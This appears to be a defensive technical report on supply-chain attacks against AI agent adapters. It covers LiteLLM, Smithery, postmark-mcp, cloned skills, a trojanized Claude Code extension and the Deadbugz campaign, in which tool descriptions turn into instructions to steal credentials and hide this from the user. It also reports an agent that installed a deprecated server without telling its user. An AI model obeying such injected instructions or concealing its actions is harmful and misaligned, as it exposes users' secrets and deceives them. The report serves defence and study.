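A one-day wait would have outlasted all five attacks in the table. It would also have protected LiteLLM's own build from the malicious Trivy release, and Dholakia and Jaff now plan to wait before upgrading packages in their pipeline. But the table contains only attacks that somebody noticed quickly. The XZ backdoor was public for about five weeks before Freund found it, so even a two-week wait would not have been enough. An attacker could also write malware that does nothing until the usual waiting periods have passed.

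The main drawback of a waiting period is that it also delays security fixes. PyPI recommends combining the wait with a vulnerability scanner, and notes that the update services Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security updates by default. The delay may also be getting more dangerous. LiteLLM says attackers can use AI agents to quickly turn a public patch into an exploit for the flaw it fixes. It plans to distribute fixes for its most serious flaws privately first, so organizations can upgrade before the details become public. Organizations that apply a waiting period to those fixes would lose some of this head start.

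Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the problem. Willison, who in September called cooldowns probably the best current defense, described them as a hope that others will spot the attack. McMahon spotted this one because his editor fetched the malicious version within minutes and a bug in the malware made it obvious. If his computer had used a three-day wait, he would not have found it that morning.

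Malware could still be detected if everyone waited, because security researchers routinely scan new PyPI packages without installing them for ordinary use. In the Telnyx case, reports from trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine. For LiteLLM, though, PyPI credits 13 reports from concerned users with speeding up its response. If everyone waited, detection would rely much more on scanners, which attackers can test their malware against beforehand.

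The attackers also tried to keep the warning from spreading. According to Snyk, 73 accounts posted 88 comments on McMahon's GitHub report in 102 seconds. The attackers then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report. Users opened another and continued the discussion elsewhere, but a less popular project might not have had enough users to do so.

### Adapters that no lockfile records

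A lockfile protects a project only if somebody has created one and the installer uses it. Many agent hosts start adapters with uvx or its JavaScript counterpart, npx. These adapters aren't part of any project on the user's computer, so no project's lockfile lists them.

In McMahon's case, a version number in the launch command would have pinned the MCP server, but the command would still have installed the latest LiteLLM. It is safer to install the adapter once in its own folder, with a lockfile for all its libraries, and have the host start that copy. This takes more work than a one-line command, and someone has to keep the copy up to date.

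A waiting period is easier to apply here than a lockfile. PyPI recommends setting it once for the whole computer, so it covers every use of pip or uv. Since uvx is part of uv, such a setting should have kept 1.82.8 off McMahon's laptop even though he didn't know his editor was installing anything. Neither a waiting period nor a lockfile controls a remote adapter.

Sometimes the agent both chooses and fetches the package. In November 2026, Glow Labs, the security company Glow's research group, published a study of coding agents that installed or recommended deprecated MCP servers, which are servers their maintainers have abandoned. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* summarizes the findings. Glow Labs read transcripts of real coding sessions from several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, with models from Anthropic,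 OpenAI and xAI.

In 98 percent of the sessions studied, the agent appeared to have taken the old package name from the model's training data. In the other 2 percent, the user had asked for it by name. In one example, a developer wanted a server for GitHub, and the agent chose an abandoned reference server from Anthropic over the one that GitHub maintains.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98 percent describes where the old name came from in those sessions, not how often agents make that mistake. Help Net Security does not report the number of sessions, so the precision of the percentage is also uncertain. Glow sells security products and has an interest in the problem, but the explanation is plausible because a model's training data can easily predate the end of a package's support.

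The download counts are separate evidence that these servers remain in use. Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. The old GitHub server alone was downloaded 185,239 times in one week. Repeated launches add to these counts, so the number of users must be far smaller.

No one had replaced these packages, so the danger is closer to that of pinning an old version. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the reference servers, the worst of them in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A malicious instruction on a web page could make that server run any command on the user's machine, although the user had approved only browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the project in May 2025 and would not fix the flaw. Requesting the latest version doesn't help, because it has the flaw too. Glow Labs had not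 yet seen any attacks that used it.

An attacker could still replace an abandoned package later. The old GitHub server has six owners on npm, and anyone who stole publishing access could release a new version. Launch commands that name no version would then fetch it, while a pinned command would keep running the old, vulnerable server.

Warnings have had little effect. In one session, an agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. npm's limits on deletion also make the packages hard to remove. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that agent hosts could refuse deprecated servers, or security tools could check commands before an agent runs them. Many hosts already support such checks. For servers already in use, Help Net Security advises security teams to search their MCP configuration files for the old package names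 and switch to the service owner's server where there is one.

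## Smithery, 2025: adapters built and run by a hosting service

Many agents use adapters that run on another company's machines, where a lockfile on the user's computer cannot control the code. Smithery, a registry for MCP servers, also built and ran thousands of them for their developers. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm GitGuardian used a flaw in Smithery's service to gain control of the cloud account that hosted these servers. They reported the flaw, and Smithery fixed it within days. An intruder with the same access could have replaced running adapters, though GitGuardian says there was no evidence of exploitation.

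### From a submitted repository to a running server

According to GitGuardian, an author submitted a GitHub repository containing the server's code and a short configuration file, and Smithery built a container image from it and ran the image on rented cloud machines. Agents connected over the network. In May 2025, Smithery also offered in its documentation to wrap servers written for local use so that clients could reach them over the web. If a server needed settings, such as an API key, Smithery passed them in the web address of each request.

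Users never had a copy of the built server. Smithery's *Build MCPs* presents this as a benefit, since users can call a hosted server without installing dependencies or needing to "be concerned about security." The security claim is partly fair because none of the code runs on the user's computer, but users depended on Smithery to run the same code that was in the repository. Smithery ranked hosted servers higher in its search results.

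### A build setting that exposed a credential

The configuration file specified which folder Smithery's build machine would include in the image. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the submitted repository. GitGuardian submitted a test server with a setting that pointed outside the repository, which gave the build access to the home folder of the account running it. One file there held a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran the hosted servers.

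The build machine presumably needed this credential to store finished images. Fly.io uses the same type of token for storing images and for controlling machines, with permissions to separate the two, but this token allowed both. It gave GitGuardian control over an account with 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers and some part of Smithery's own infrastructure. The researchers ran a harmless command on one hosted server with full administrator rights. They also recorded incoming traffic on a server, which contained a client's key for the Brave search service. The build isolation that TanStack lacked would have kept the credential out of reach of a customer's build.

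GitGuardian found the flaw on June 10, 2025, and reported it on June 13 with a complete demonstration. Smithery acknowledged the report the same day. It replaced the credential and partly fixed the flaw on June 14, then completed the repair on June 15. GitGuardian published its account on October 15.

*Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) also reports no sign of exploitation. Neither account specifies which records, if any, were searched, so this is weaker evidence than an audit like Cline's. GitGuardian's opening summary overstates the harm when it says the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers." The rest of its account supports only the claim that an attacker could have compromised them.

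### How a running adapter could have changed

If the calendar team had hosted version 1.4 of its adapter at Smithery, an intruder with the Fly.io token could have changed the program inside the running container to send a copy of every new event to a second address. The repository, the listing and the adapter's web address would have stayed the same, and the tool definitions could have too. The change would probably have lasted only until the machine restarted from its original image.

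If the token also allowed uploads, as a build machine's token normally must, the intruder could instead have stored an altered image and started the adapter from it. The alteration would have persisted through restarts until Smithery next built the adapter.

The calendar team would have found nothing wrong in its repository. Smithery was in a better position to notice a replacement, because it could have compared the running image with the one its build machine had produced and looked for commands its staff had not sent.

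GitGuardian found that most MCP servers rely on long-lived keys to reach the services behind them. An intruder who had copied those keys could have kept using them after the host was repaired, until each user replaced them. Users would have had no reason to do so unless somebody told them about the break-in. An altered server could also have returned text designed to manipulate the user's agent.

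### What a user could have checked

The table applies each control to the altered calendar adapter, assuming that the team and Smithery had offered all of them.

| Control | What it authenticates | Result for the altered adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Package digest | The bytes of a file the user holds | The user has no file to check |
| Author's signature | The author's approval of particular code | Still valid for the code in the repository |
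| Provenance attestation | The builder and source of a particular image | Still accurate for the original image |
| Encrypted connection | Control of the web domain | Valid |
| Stored digest of the tool definitions | The text sent to the model | Matches, if the intruder left the text alone |

Even a full set of signed records would not have proved that the program answering the agent came from the image they described. The user could have asked the server which version or image it was running, but an altered server could have reported the old one.

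The encrypted connection is the only one of these controls that every user of a remote adapter already has. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) distinguishes it from the login that many remote servers require to confirm that the user may use the service. Neither shows whether the user's organization has approved the server as a source of tools.

A domain can also change owners. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that the security firm Ox Security examined 5,095 hostnames from three MCP registries and found that over 2 percent no longer led anywhere. Some of these were for sale. A buyer could obtain a valid certificate for the name and run a new program at the address that users had approved.

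Metere proposes an admission check that a server must pass before an agent host will use it. The server publishes a short signed document that gives its identity, publisher, version and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The host verifies the signature with keys its operator chose in advance, then calls only the tools on a fixed list for that server. Metere's company, Enclawed, already ships this check in its agent software.

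The fixed list would have blocked any new tool that an intruder added to the calendar adapter, such as one that deletes every event. The signed document would not have revealed the altered code, because it contains no digest of the running program and the altered server could have kept publishing it. Metere acknowledges that the scheme does not stop an approved server from misbehaving within its allowed tools. The scheme also requires servers to publish these documents, which public MCP servers do not yet do. Enclawed therefore had to use its own signed extension, which lists the permitted tools, to connect its agent to Google's Gmail server.

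### What a host would have to supply

To let users check its code, a host would first have to publish a signed digest of each release's image. Outsiders could then rebuild the image, or at least compare its files with the source, to decide whether to trust the digest, but they still would not know whether the host was running that image.

The host's machines would also need their own admission check to refuse any image not on an approved list. Stacklok's *Inside Dockyard* gives an example rule for Kyverno, a tool that enforces such checks on clusters of container machines. The rule admits only images with a passing security scan that Stacklok's own build workflow has signed. At Smithery, a similar rule could have blocked an altered image, unless the stolen token also let the intruder change the rule. It would not have stopped commands inside a container that was already running. Users would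 also have had to trust Smithery's claim that the rule was in force.

Remote attestation can replace part of that trust with evidence from the hardware. The host runs the adapter in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the processor shields from the rest of the system. The processor computes a digest of the software loaded there, called a measurement, and signs it with a key rooted in the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that without this evidence, an attacker could modify the code before loading it, or run a different program that imitates the real one, and the customer could not tell.

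For the calendar adapter, suppose the team publishes 91fe03c2 as the measurement of version 1.4 (a made-up and shortened value). A typical check would work as follows:

1. The agent's client sends the server a random number and asks for an attestation report.
2. The server gives the processor that number, along with a digest of the public key it uses for encrypted connections.
3. The processor adds the measurement of the loaded software and signs the whole report.
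4. The client verifies the signature with the chip manufacturer's certificates and confirms that the random number and the key are the right ones.
5. The client compares the measurement with 91fe03c2. If the report contains 5a7d1e88 instead, the client disconnects before sending any calendar data.

The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report. Without the key, an altered server could forward a genuine report from an untouched copy running elsewhere.

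A launch measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. GitGuardian used Fly.io's management interface to run its commands on machines that had already started. If the attested software had accepted such commands, an intruder could have altered the adapter without changing the launch measurement, 91fe03c2. The measured software therefore has to block that kind of access, and somebody has to check that it does.

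The hardware's protection also has limits. According to *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks’*, a person with physical access to the server can break it, for example by attaching a device to the server's memory connections, so users still have to trust whoever runs the data center. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that some large cloud companies put their own verification service between the customer and the chip. A customer of Microsoft's service, for instance, relies on Microsoft's signature and cannot verify the hardware's claim independently.

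### Connecting a measurement to source code

A matching measurement is useful only if the user knows which source code produced it. A reproducible build can show this, but rebuilding often fails, and many hosted adapters are proprietary.

*Kettle* (2026) moves the build into attested hardware. After the build, the processor signs a report that contains the SHA-256 digest of the provenance record, so users do not have to trust the operator of the build machine. If the source is confidential, its owner can confirm that the machine is running a genuine release of Kettle before sending the code over a connection that ends inside the protected environment.

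*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) combines this kind of build with an automated audit of the same source, also inside attested hardware. A user could then confirm that the running program came from source that had passed the audit, without seeing the source or the program. The prototype runs Bandit, a security scanner for Python code. The approach is promising for a company that will not publish its adapter, but the proof covers only what the audit tested. If the scanner missed a line that copied appointments to a stranger, the proof would still show that the source had passed.

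### Hosts and catalogs in 2026

The container company Docker runs one of the better-documented catalogs of MCP servers. In July 2025, server authors could build their own images or have Docker build them, and only the images Docker built came with its signatures and provenance (Docker, 2025). By August 2026, Docker was building and signing every server in the catalog that runs on the user's machine.

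Each of these local servers is tied to an exact source commit. Docker (2025) shows how to verify the signature on an image and read the commit from it. The sample command downloads Docker's public key from a GitHub repository, so anyone who uses it must also trust that repository. A successful check shows that Docker vouches for the image and names a particular commit as its source. Someone would have to rebuild the image to confirm that the commit produces it.

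Docker looks for new commits every night and proposes updates. AI agents review the changes in isolated containers, as a precaution against prompt injection. When Docker described the system in December 2025, critical findings blocked an update, but high-risk findings produced only a warning. People still read the reports, but Docker planned to approve most updates automatically.

Users can enforce some of these checks themselves. According to Docker, its gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its adapters, can verify an image's signature before using the image. *Your Org, Your Tools* (Coleman, 2025) explains how a company can copy the catalog and its images to its own registry, so that the company decides when its agents receive a new version.

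Stacklok's Dockyard does similar work for servers that authors publish only as packages. It takes a release from npm, PyPI or Go's package system, scans it, and publishes a signed container image with provenance. The signature shows that Dockyard packaged the release, but the release may not match the project's source. In May 2026, Dockyard only issued a warning when the original author's provenance was missing or invalid. The sample entry in Stacklok's announcement pairs version 2.2.0 of a package with source tag v1.0.17, which a stricter check would have to resolve.

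An organization can also run the adapters itself and let its employees connect to them. Stacklok's free ToolHive software does this on a single computer or a cluster, and its registry component signs servers and verifies provenance, according to Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026). Employees then use the adapters remotely, but the organization controls which images run.

These protections do not cover adapters that outside companies run. Docker's catalog includes remote services for GitHub, Notion and Linear, which run on the providers' own machines. Stacklok also lists remote servers and acknowledges that they "don't get the same security guarantees."

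Remote attestation for MCP servers exists, but mostly in small or early projects. In April 2025, the cloud company Phala launched a hosting service that runs each server in a trusted execution environment. Phala's *Unleashing AI Potential* says users can verify a server's attestation report before copying its connection details. This is the company's own claim, and a check at that point would not detect a later change unless the client repeated it. Phala also says the report includes a digest of the file describing the deployment. That digest identifies the code only if the file names each container image by its own digest, not by a movable tag such as "latest".

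An open-source demonstration listed on Glama, attestable-mcp-server, includes the hardware evidence in the server's certificate, so a suitable client can verify the server's code every time it connects. Another project, *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, attests only the gateway that decides which tool calls to allow. The tool server behind the gateway runs outside the protected hardware, so an intruder could alter it without affecting the gateway's measurement.

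Commercial services can offer this kind of check to ordinary customers. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes one that lets customers of a hosted language model confirm what code is running before they send any data. Operators of remote adapters could offer one too, but their customers' agent software would have to support it.

Smithery has moved away from the arrangement that GitGuardian tested. In January 2026, Smithery (2026) announced that free hosting would end on March 1 and that it was testing a rebuilt platform with paying customers. It cited limits in the old design and did not mention the security flaw. Smithery's *Publish* guide now has authors either run the server elsewhere, with Smithery's gateway forwarding requests to it, or upload a bundle that users download and run. The guide does not mention paid hosting, and the documentation of xmcp, a framework for building MCP servers,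 calls Smithery "a registry, not a hosting provider."

The bundle gives users a file again, so they can record its digest and keep an old version. The gateway puts Smithery between the user and the author's server, and the user's encrypted connection presumably ends at Smithery. The tools shown on the listing may not come from the author's server, because authors can enter them by hand when Smithery's automatic scan fails.

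| Type of adapter | Who controls the running code | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Local server from Docker's catalog | The user | Docker's signature, the image digest and the named source commit |
| Image from Stacklok's Dockyard | The user | Stacklok's signature, provenance and scan result |
| Bundle from Smithery | The user | The digest of the downloaded file |
| Ordinary remote server | The provider | The web domain and the tool definitions |
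| Remote server at Phala | The provider, within attested hardware | The attestation report, by Phala's account |

Users of an ordinary remote server can do more to limit the damage from a replacement than to detect it. GitGuardian recommends replacing permanent keys with OAuth, a login standard that can issue credentials with narrow permissions and short lifetimes. If the calendar adapter held a token that could only create events and expired after an hour, an intruder could not use it to read old appointments or to get in the next day. But the intruder could still copy every new event that passed through the adapter and collect fresh tokens for as long as the altered program kept running.

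## postmark-mcp, 2025: a copied adapter that changed in an update

Postmark sends email on behalf of companies. Its official MCP server, kept in a public GitHub repository, lets agents send messages, fill in email templates and track campaigns. In September 2025, an outsider copied the server's code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The first versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 began sending the outsider a copy of every outgoing email.

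The attacks on Cline, MemOS and LiteLLM all depended on stolen credentials, but the publisher of postmark-mcp used his own npm account. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident, so anyone could take the name.

### The extra recipient

Koi, the security firm that reported the package, found the change on line 231 of the program. The new line blind-copied each message to an address at a domain that appeared to belong to another of the developer's side projects. The email still arrived normally, and its other recipients could not see the added address. According to Koi, nothing else changed in that version.

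A user would have had few chances to notice. An approval prompt shows the recipient, subject and text that the model supplied, but the adapter added the extra address afterwards. The tool definitions presumably stayed the same, so a stored digest of them would have matched. Monitoring the adapter's network connections would probably not have helped either, because the adapter had to contact Postmark anyway to send mail, and Postmark's servers would have delivered the extra copy.

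The best evidence was in the user's email logs, where each message had a recipient the user had not entered. Both Koi and Postmark advised users to check those logs.

When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm and did not reply. This prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines could keep forwarding mail.

### Two days of clean versions

Koi reports that people downloaded the package 1,500 times a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Both figures can be right if the package was available for only about ten days, because at Koi's rate it would have passed 1,643 early in its second week. The Hacker News dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record that identifies the package as malicious, appeared on September 26. Koi's phrase "every single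 week" therefore suggests a much longer history than the package had.

Koi also gives the impression that the package had been safe for a long time. It describes developers recommending the adapter to their teams and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns. However, it gives no dates for the clean versions, and the dates in The Hacker News leave only two days for all of them. Fifteen releases in two days could come from a developer struggling to get a package to work, or from someone who wanted it to look well maintained. They are not a record of reliable service. (Koi counts 15 clean versions but numbers them from 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, which would make 16 unless the developer skipped one.)

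The developer added the hidden recipient only two days after the first upload, so he may well have planned it from the beginning. It is also possible, as Koi speculates, that an honest developer may have run into financial trouble or received an offer he couldn't refuse.

Koi's estimate of the damage is a guess, as Koi itself says. It assumes that 20 percent of the weekly downloads, or 300, were in active use, and that each belonged to a different organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. But some downloads were of clean versions, one organization can download a package many times, and automated scanners and mirrors also fetch new releases. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a confirmed victim.

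The OSV record appeared nine days after the malicious release, so a one-week waiting period might have ended before any public warning. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15, however, would have kept the clean code.

### Why a signature would have accepted the update

Users of this package could have made two separate mistakes. The first was installing version 1.0.15 in the belief that it came from Postmark. This was impersonation, but no one had replaced anything, and the adapter did what its users wanted. The second was accepting version 1.0.16 as an ordinary update. Different code then began running under a name the user had already approved, which is substitution in the wider sense.

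The same person controlled the npm package before and after the change. A user's installer could record the publisher's signing key at the first installation and refuse later releases signed with a different key. This check would have accepted version 1.0.16, because the developer would have signed it with the same key as version 1.0.15. It could have blocked the bad releases of Cline and MemOS if the thieves had the publishing token but not the signing key.

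Provenance would have had the same limitation if users had accepted whatever repository the package named. The developer could have built both versions in his own repository, and both attestations would have been accurate. An independent rebuild from that repository would have reproduced the extra line. pnpm's "no-downgrade" rule, which checks for weaker publishing evidence than before, would have found the same evidence for both versions.

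Comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have revealed the change quickly, since there was only one line of code to read. Koi says its software flagged the package because the package's behavior changed in 1.0.16. Koi sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in the claim, but the claim is plausible because a new email recipient is unusual in a minor update.

### What Postmark's repository would have shown

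According to The Hacker News, the npm package was a replica of Postmark's original except for the line added in version 1.0.16. Postmark's code was public, so anyone could have found that line almost immediately by comparing the package with the right commit.

A careful user who made the same comparison with an earlier version, such as 1.0.15, would have found Postmark's own code and might reasonably have installed it. But the comparison would have covered only that version, and the outsider could still release another.

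A reviewer might also have had to work out which Postmark commit to compare the package with. Postmark had no npm releases to compare with, and its developers could have changed their code after the outsider copied it. A reviewer who used the newest commit might then have had to separate Postmark's changes from the outsider's.

A provenance check tied to Postmark's repository would have been stronger because it could have blocked the package starting with version 1.0.0. The user's installer would have needed a rule to accept postmark-mcp only from a particular workflow in that repository. The outsider who copied the code could not have run that workflow without breaking into the project.

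The rule would have been useful only if Postmark had also published the adapter on npm with provenance. Otherwise it would have rejected every version, though the user would at least have learned that no official package existed. The user would also have needed to get the repository's name from Postmark's documentation rather than from a link on the package's npm page, which the outsider wrote.

### Cloned skills that changed after gaining installs

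Attackers used a similar method in 2026 with agent skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a particular task. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a public skill registry called skills.sh. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* summarizes an investigation by the security firm Zenity Labs, which found attackers publishing clones of existing skills under similar names.

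The clones were harmless at first. Once the clones had enough installs, the attackers added instructions telling the agent to gather passwords, cloud credentials and login keys and send them out. As with postmark-mcp, the same party controlled each clone's name before and after the change. But these attackers could tell the agent to do the stealing, so the harmful part of an update could be ordinary prose.

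Zenity counted more than 1.7 million installs across one family of skills. That figure counts installs, not people, and the firm could not say how many users the attackers had harmed. It also found hundreds of empty package names that someone appeared to be holding for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but users still had to delete their installed copies themselves.

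The registry shows automated security audit results, but a later campaign suggests that they offer weak protection. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that an attacker copied nine popular skills, kept their normal functions and added a hidden Windows program that steals passwords. On November 26, skills.sh still offered one of the copies and showed that it had passed audits by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. Researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits had already bypassed all three audits with simple techniques in June.

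These later copies appear to have been malicious from their first release, so they involve impersonation but not substitution. They are still relevant to the clones that Zenity found, because if an audit can miss a program that is already in the package, a clean result is even weaker evidence of what the publisher will add later.

Popularity was no more reliable. Five of the fake plugins reached GitHub's list of trending projects with a combined 2,482 stars, and the security firm AIR thinks the attacker very probably bought the stars. Installs are harder to interpret because some come from real users. Those users may have been satisfied with the harmless version, and their installs made the skill look safer to the next person.

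### The Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

On October 29, 2026, users of the code editor Cursor received altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace. The copies were numbered 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Like Cline, the extension calls tool adapters but is not one.

The attacker used a stolen credential to put files "directly on the cache" that serves the marketplace, according to Cursor's incident report, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The attacker's files were behind a genuine listing with the real publisher's name, though the attacker had not registered a similar name or taken over Anthropic's account.

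Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) dates the report to November 13. It traced the theft to Fireworks AI, a company that runs language models for Cursor. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* gives the sequence:

1. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it.
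2. The attacker used the key to copy records of old coding sessions, some of which contained users' unredacted credentials.
3. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's internal tools.
4. The attacker found a credential there that gave access to the marketplace cache.

Earlier reports had explained the attack differently. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) relayed a claim that Anthropic's verified account had published the package. It probably looked that way to users, since the package appeared under Anthropic's name. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported that the package was on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor and similar editors use because Microsoft restricts its own marketplace to Microsoft products. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, however, the attack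 compromised neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's genuine extension. Cursor's later explanation is more convincing because it followed an investigation of Cursor's own systems.

The altered file looked like the normal extension except for code added at the start, which ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The code tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in to the computer, and it reported the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords or keys. Errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights blocked the remote login on most Windows and Mac machines, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). The malware also left files outside the extension, so uninstalling the extension did not remove them.

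The copies were available for about 11 hours, and Cursor says they reached at most 5,000 users. The security firm Phorion detected the malware on users' machines. Cursor then took the whole marketplace offline and rebuilt it.

Open VSX would have had little chance to stop this. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, announced automated scans of new extensions when they are published in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). The attacker inserted the files later in the delivery process, after any such scan would have run.

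A signature could have caught this replacement, although it would not have helped against postmark-mcp. If Anthropic had signed its extension and Cursor's editor had checked each download with Anthropic's public key, the altered copies would have failed the check. Cursor could also have compared the files in its cache with those on Open VSX, and would have found either that the digests differed or that Open VSX had no such version.

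| Case | Who controlled the name | What the marketplace checked | Comparison that could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp on npm | The outsider, from the first upload | The uploader's right to the package name | Version 1.0.15, or Postmark's repository |
| Cloned skills on skills.sh | The attackers, from the first upload | The content, with automated audits | The clone's earlier version, or the original skill |
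| Claude Code on Cursor's marketplace | Anthropic, but the attacker controlled the cached file | No check that stopped a file placed in the cache | Anthropic's own copy |

### Familiar names that nobody had claimed

The outsider could use Postmark's name because npm and GitHub assign names separately. Extension marketplaces do too, so if a developer publishes an extension on Microsoft's marketplace but doesn't register its name on Open VSX, a stranger can claim it there.

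Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes editors that recommended extensions missing from Open VSX because of an inherited configuration file. A stranger could have uploaded an extension under one of the missing names, and developers who followed the editor's recommendation would have installed it. The Eclipse Foundation verified the names that Koi reported and took further precautions across the registry.

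The problem continued in 2026, when Pluto Security (2026) found copied extensions on Open VSX that cited a genuine project's repository but had been published by an unrelated account. Some used names associated with AI tools, including Claude, Gemini and Cline. A user who followed the link would have found the real project and its history, but no evidence that its developers had made the extension.

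TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* adds that Pluto identified 150 such names in July. Those extensions were not actively malicious at the time, but someone had modified many of them to run whenever the editor started. As with the harmless early versions of postmark-mcp, their publishers could change them in a later update. In the separate group of 77 counterfeits, researchers found no theft of source code or credentials, but some listings claimed that certain build data stayed on the user's machine when the code transmitted it.

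A company can reduce this risk by registering its product names on the main marketplaces before it has anything to publish there and by listing its official packages in its documentation. Neither step helps users who search a marketplace for a product and take the first result.

### What the official MCP Registry checks

The official MCP Registry ties each server's name to an account or a domain to make impersonation harder. It only lists adapters, which are hosted on npm, PyPI or another package registry.

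Names in the catalog begin with a reversed web address. A developer who logs in through GitHub can use a name that starts with "io.github" and their account name. To use a company's domain, publishers must prove they control it, for example by adding a record to the domain's settings. If the calendar team owned calendarteam.com, only that team could list an adapter as "com.calendarteam/calendar".

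The registry also checks that the listing and the package belong together. It looks for the listing's server name in an npm package's manifest or a PyPI package's description. The calendar team can add the name there because it publishes the package. A stranger who tried to list the team's package under another name would fail the check.

A registry listing names an exact package version and can include the file's SHA-256 digest. The digest is required for downloadable MCP bundles and optional for npm and PyPI packages. The publisher supplies the digest, and the registry records it without checking it against the file. The client is responsible for checking the file against the digest before running the adapter.

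These rules would have kept the outsider from listing postmark-mcp under Postmark's domain, but he could still have listed it under his own GitHub account with "postmark-mcp" as the last part of the name. He could then have submitted version 1.0.16 as a normal update with the correct digest of the malicious file, and the account, package and digest would all have matched.

A recorded digest is more useful when the attacker controls only the file. If someone altered the calendar adapter in a company's cache, as happened to the Claude Code extension at Cursor, a client could compare the download with the digest in the team's listing and reject it if they didn't match. To pass this check, the attacker would also have to change the listing, which would require control of the team's account or domain.

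The MCP Registry leaves malware scanning to the package registries and to other catalogs that reuse its listings. If a client shows only a title such as "Postmark" instead of the full name, the user cannot see whether the listing belongs to the company's domain or to a stranger's GitHub account. A user who copies an npx command from a web page gets the adapter directly from npm, without the MCP Registry's checks.

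## Deadbugz, 2026: tool descriptions rewritten after installation

The digest in a registry listing covers an adapter's files, but not the tool definitions it generates while running. In August 2026, the security firm Pillar Security disclosed a campaign that exploited this gap. Someone offered open-source projects an MCP server called productivity-suite, which behaved normally for three tool calls and then sent the agent instructions to look for passwords and keys. Pillar named the campaign Deadbugz, after a file that some of the offers mentioned.

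### Three ordinary calls

In *Deadbugz*, Fogel (2026) counted 23 pull requests that one GitHub account created within 74 minutes on August 10. They went to unrelated AI, MCP and developer-tool projects. Seventeen added the server's web address to an MCP configuration, so that an agent using the configuration would connect to it. Four pointed to a hidden Python file in the user's home folder, though Fogel does not explain how the file would have gotten there. The other two were submissions to directories or listings.

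The server offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarizing it. It also counted each client's tool calls. Once the count reached three, the next list of tools it sent replaced the ordinary descriptions with instructions to find login keys, Amazon cloud credentials, the user's command history and similar files, and to hide this from the user. The server made the same change to its prompts, which are ready-made instructions that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools. Pillar triggered the change on the live server by sending it only harmless text.

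A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen only the harmless descriptions. Testing with more calls would have exposed this server, but another attacker could set the threshold at 300 calls or wait for a particular date.

The remote server could not read files on the user's computer, so it needed the agent to read them with another tool. The harm from a remote adapter can therefore extend beyond the data that passes through it. Trail of Bits uses the term "line jumping" for malicious descriptions that influence the model before it calls any tool. The user might never see an approval prompt for the malicious tool, because the agent doesn't have to call it again. A prompt for the file-reading tool could still stop the theft. Fogel recommends that hosts enforce their own rules for reading sensitive files, regardless of any instructions in a remote description.

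Fogel names no victims. When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed, four were open, and nobody had merged any of them through GitHub. A maintainer could still have copied a change by hand, or a user could have found the server some other way. The server's code could report each new connection and each triggered change to an address its operator chose, so the operator may know whether anyone reached the third call. The malicious text contained a Bitcoin address, which Fogel considers useful for linking related attacks but not evidence that anyone paid.

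Fogel cites an earlier demonstration of the technique. In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs built a harmless-looking server that later changed its description. The new text manipulated an agent into sending the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a separate, trusted adapter.

### Why the program's digest and signature still match

The source code of productivity-suite contained the malicious text from the start, along with the counter that released it. The program was the same before and after the third call. If a user had installed a local copy, its digest and any signature would have matched every time. An independent rebuild would have reproduced the counter and the text, and pinning the version would have kept both in place.

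The repository was public, so reading the source would have revealed the attack. That would not work for a server that downloads its tool descriptions from elsewhere or reads them from a database its operator can edit, because its source code might contain nothing suspicious. The descriptions could still change without any change to the server's files.

Only the text the server sent to the agent had changed. A client can detect this only if it keeps a record of the text the user approved.

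### What the 2026 specification requires

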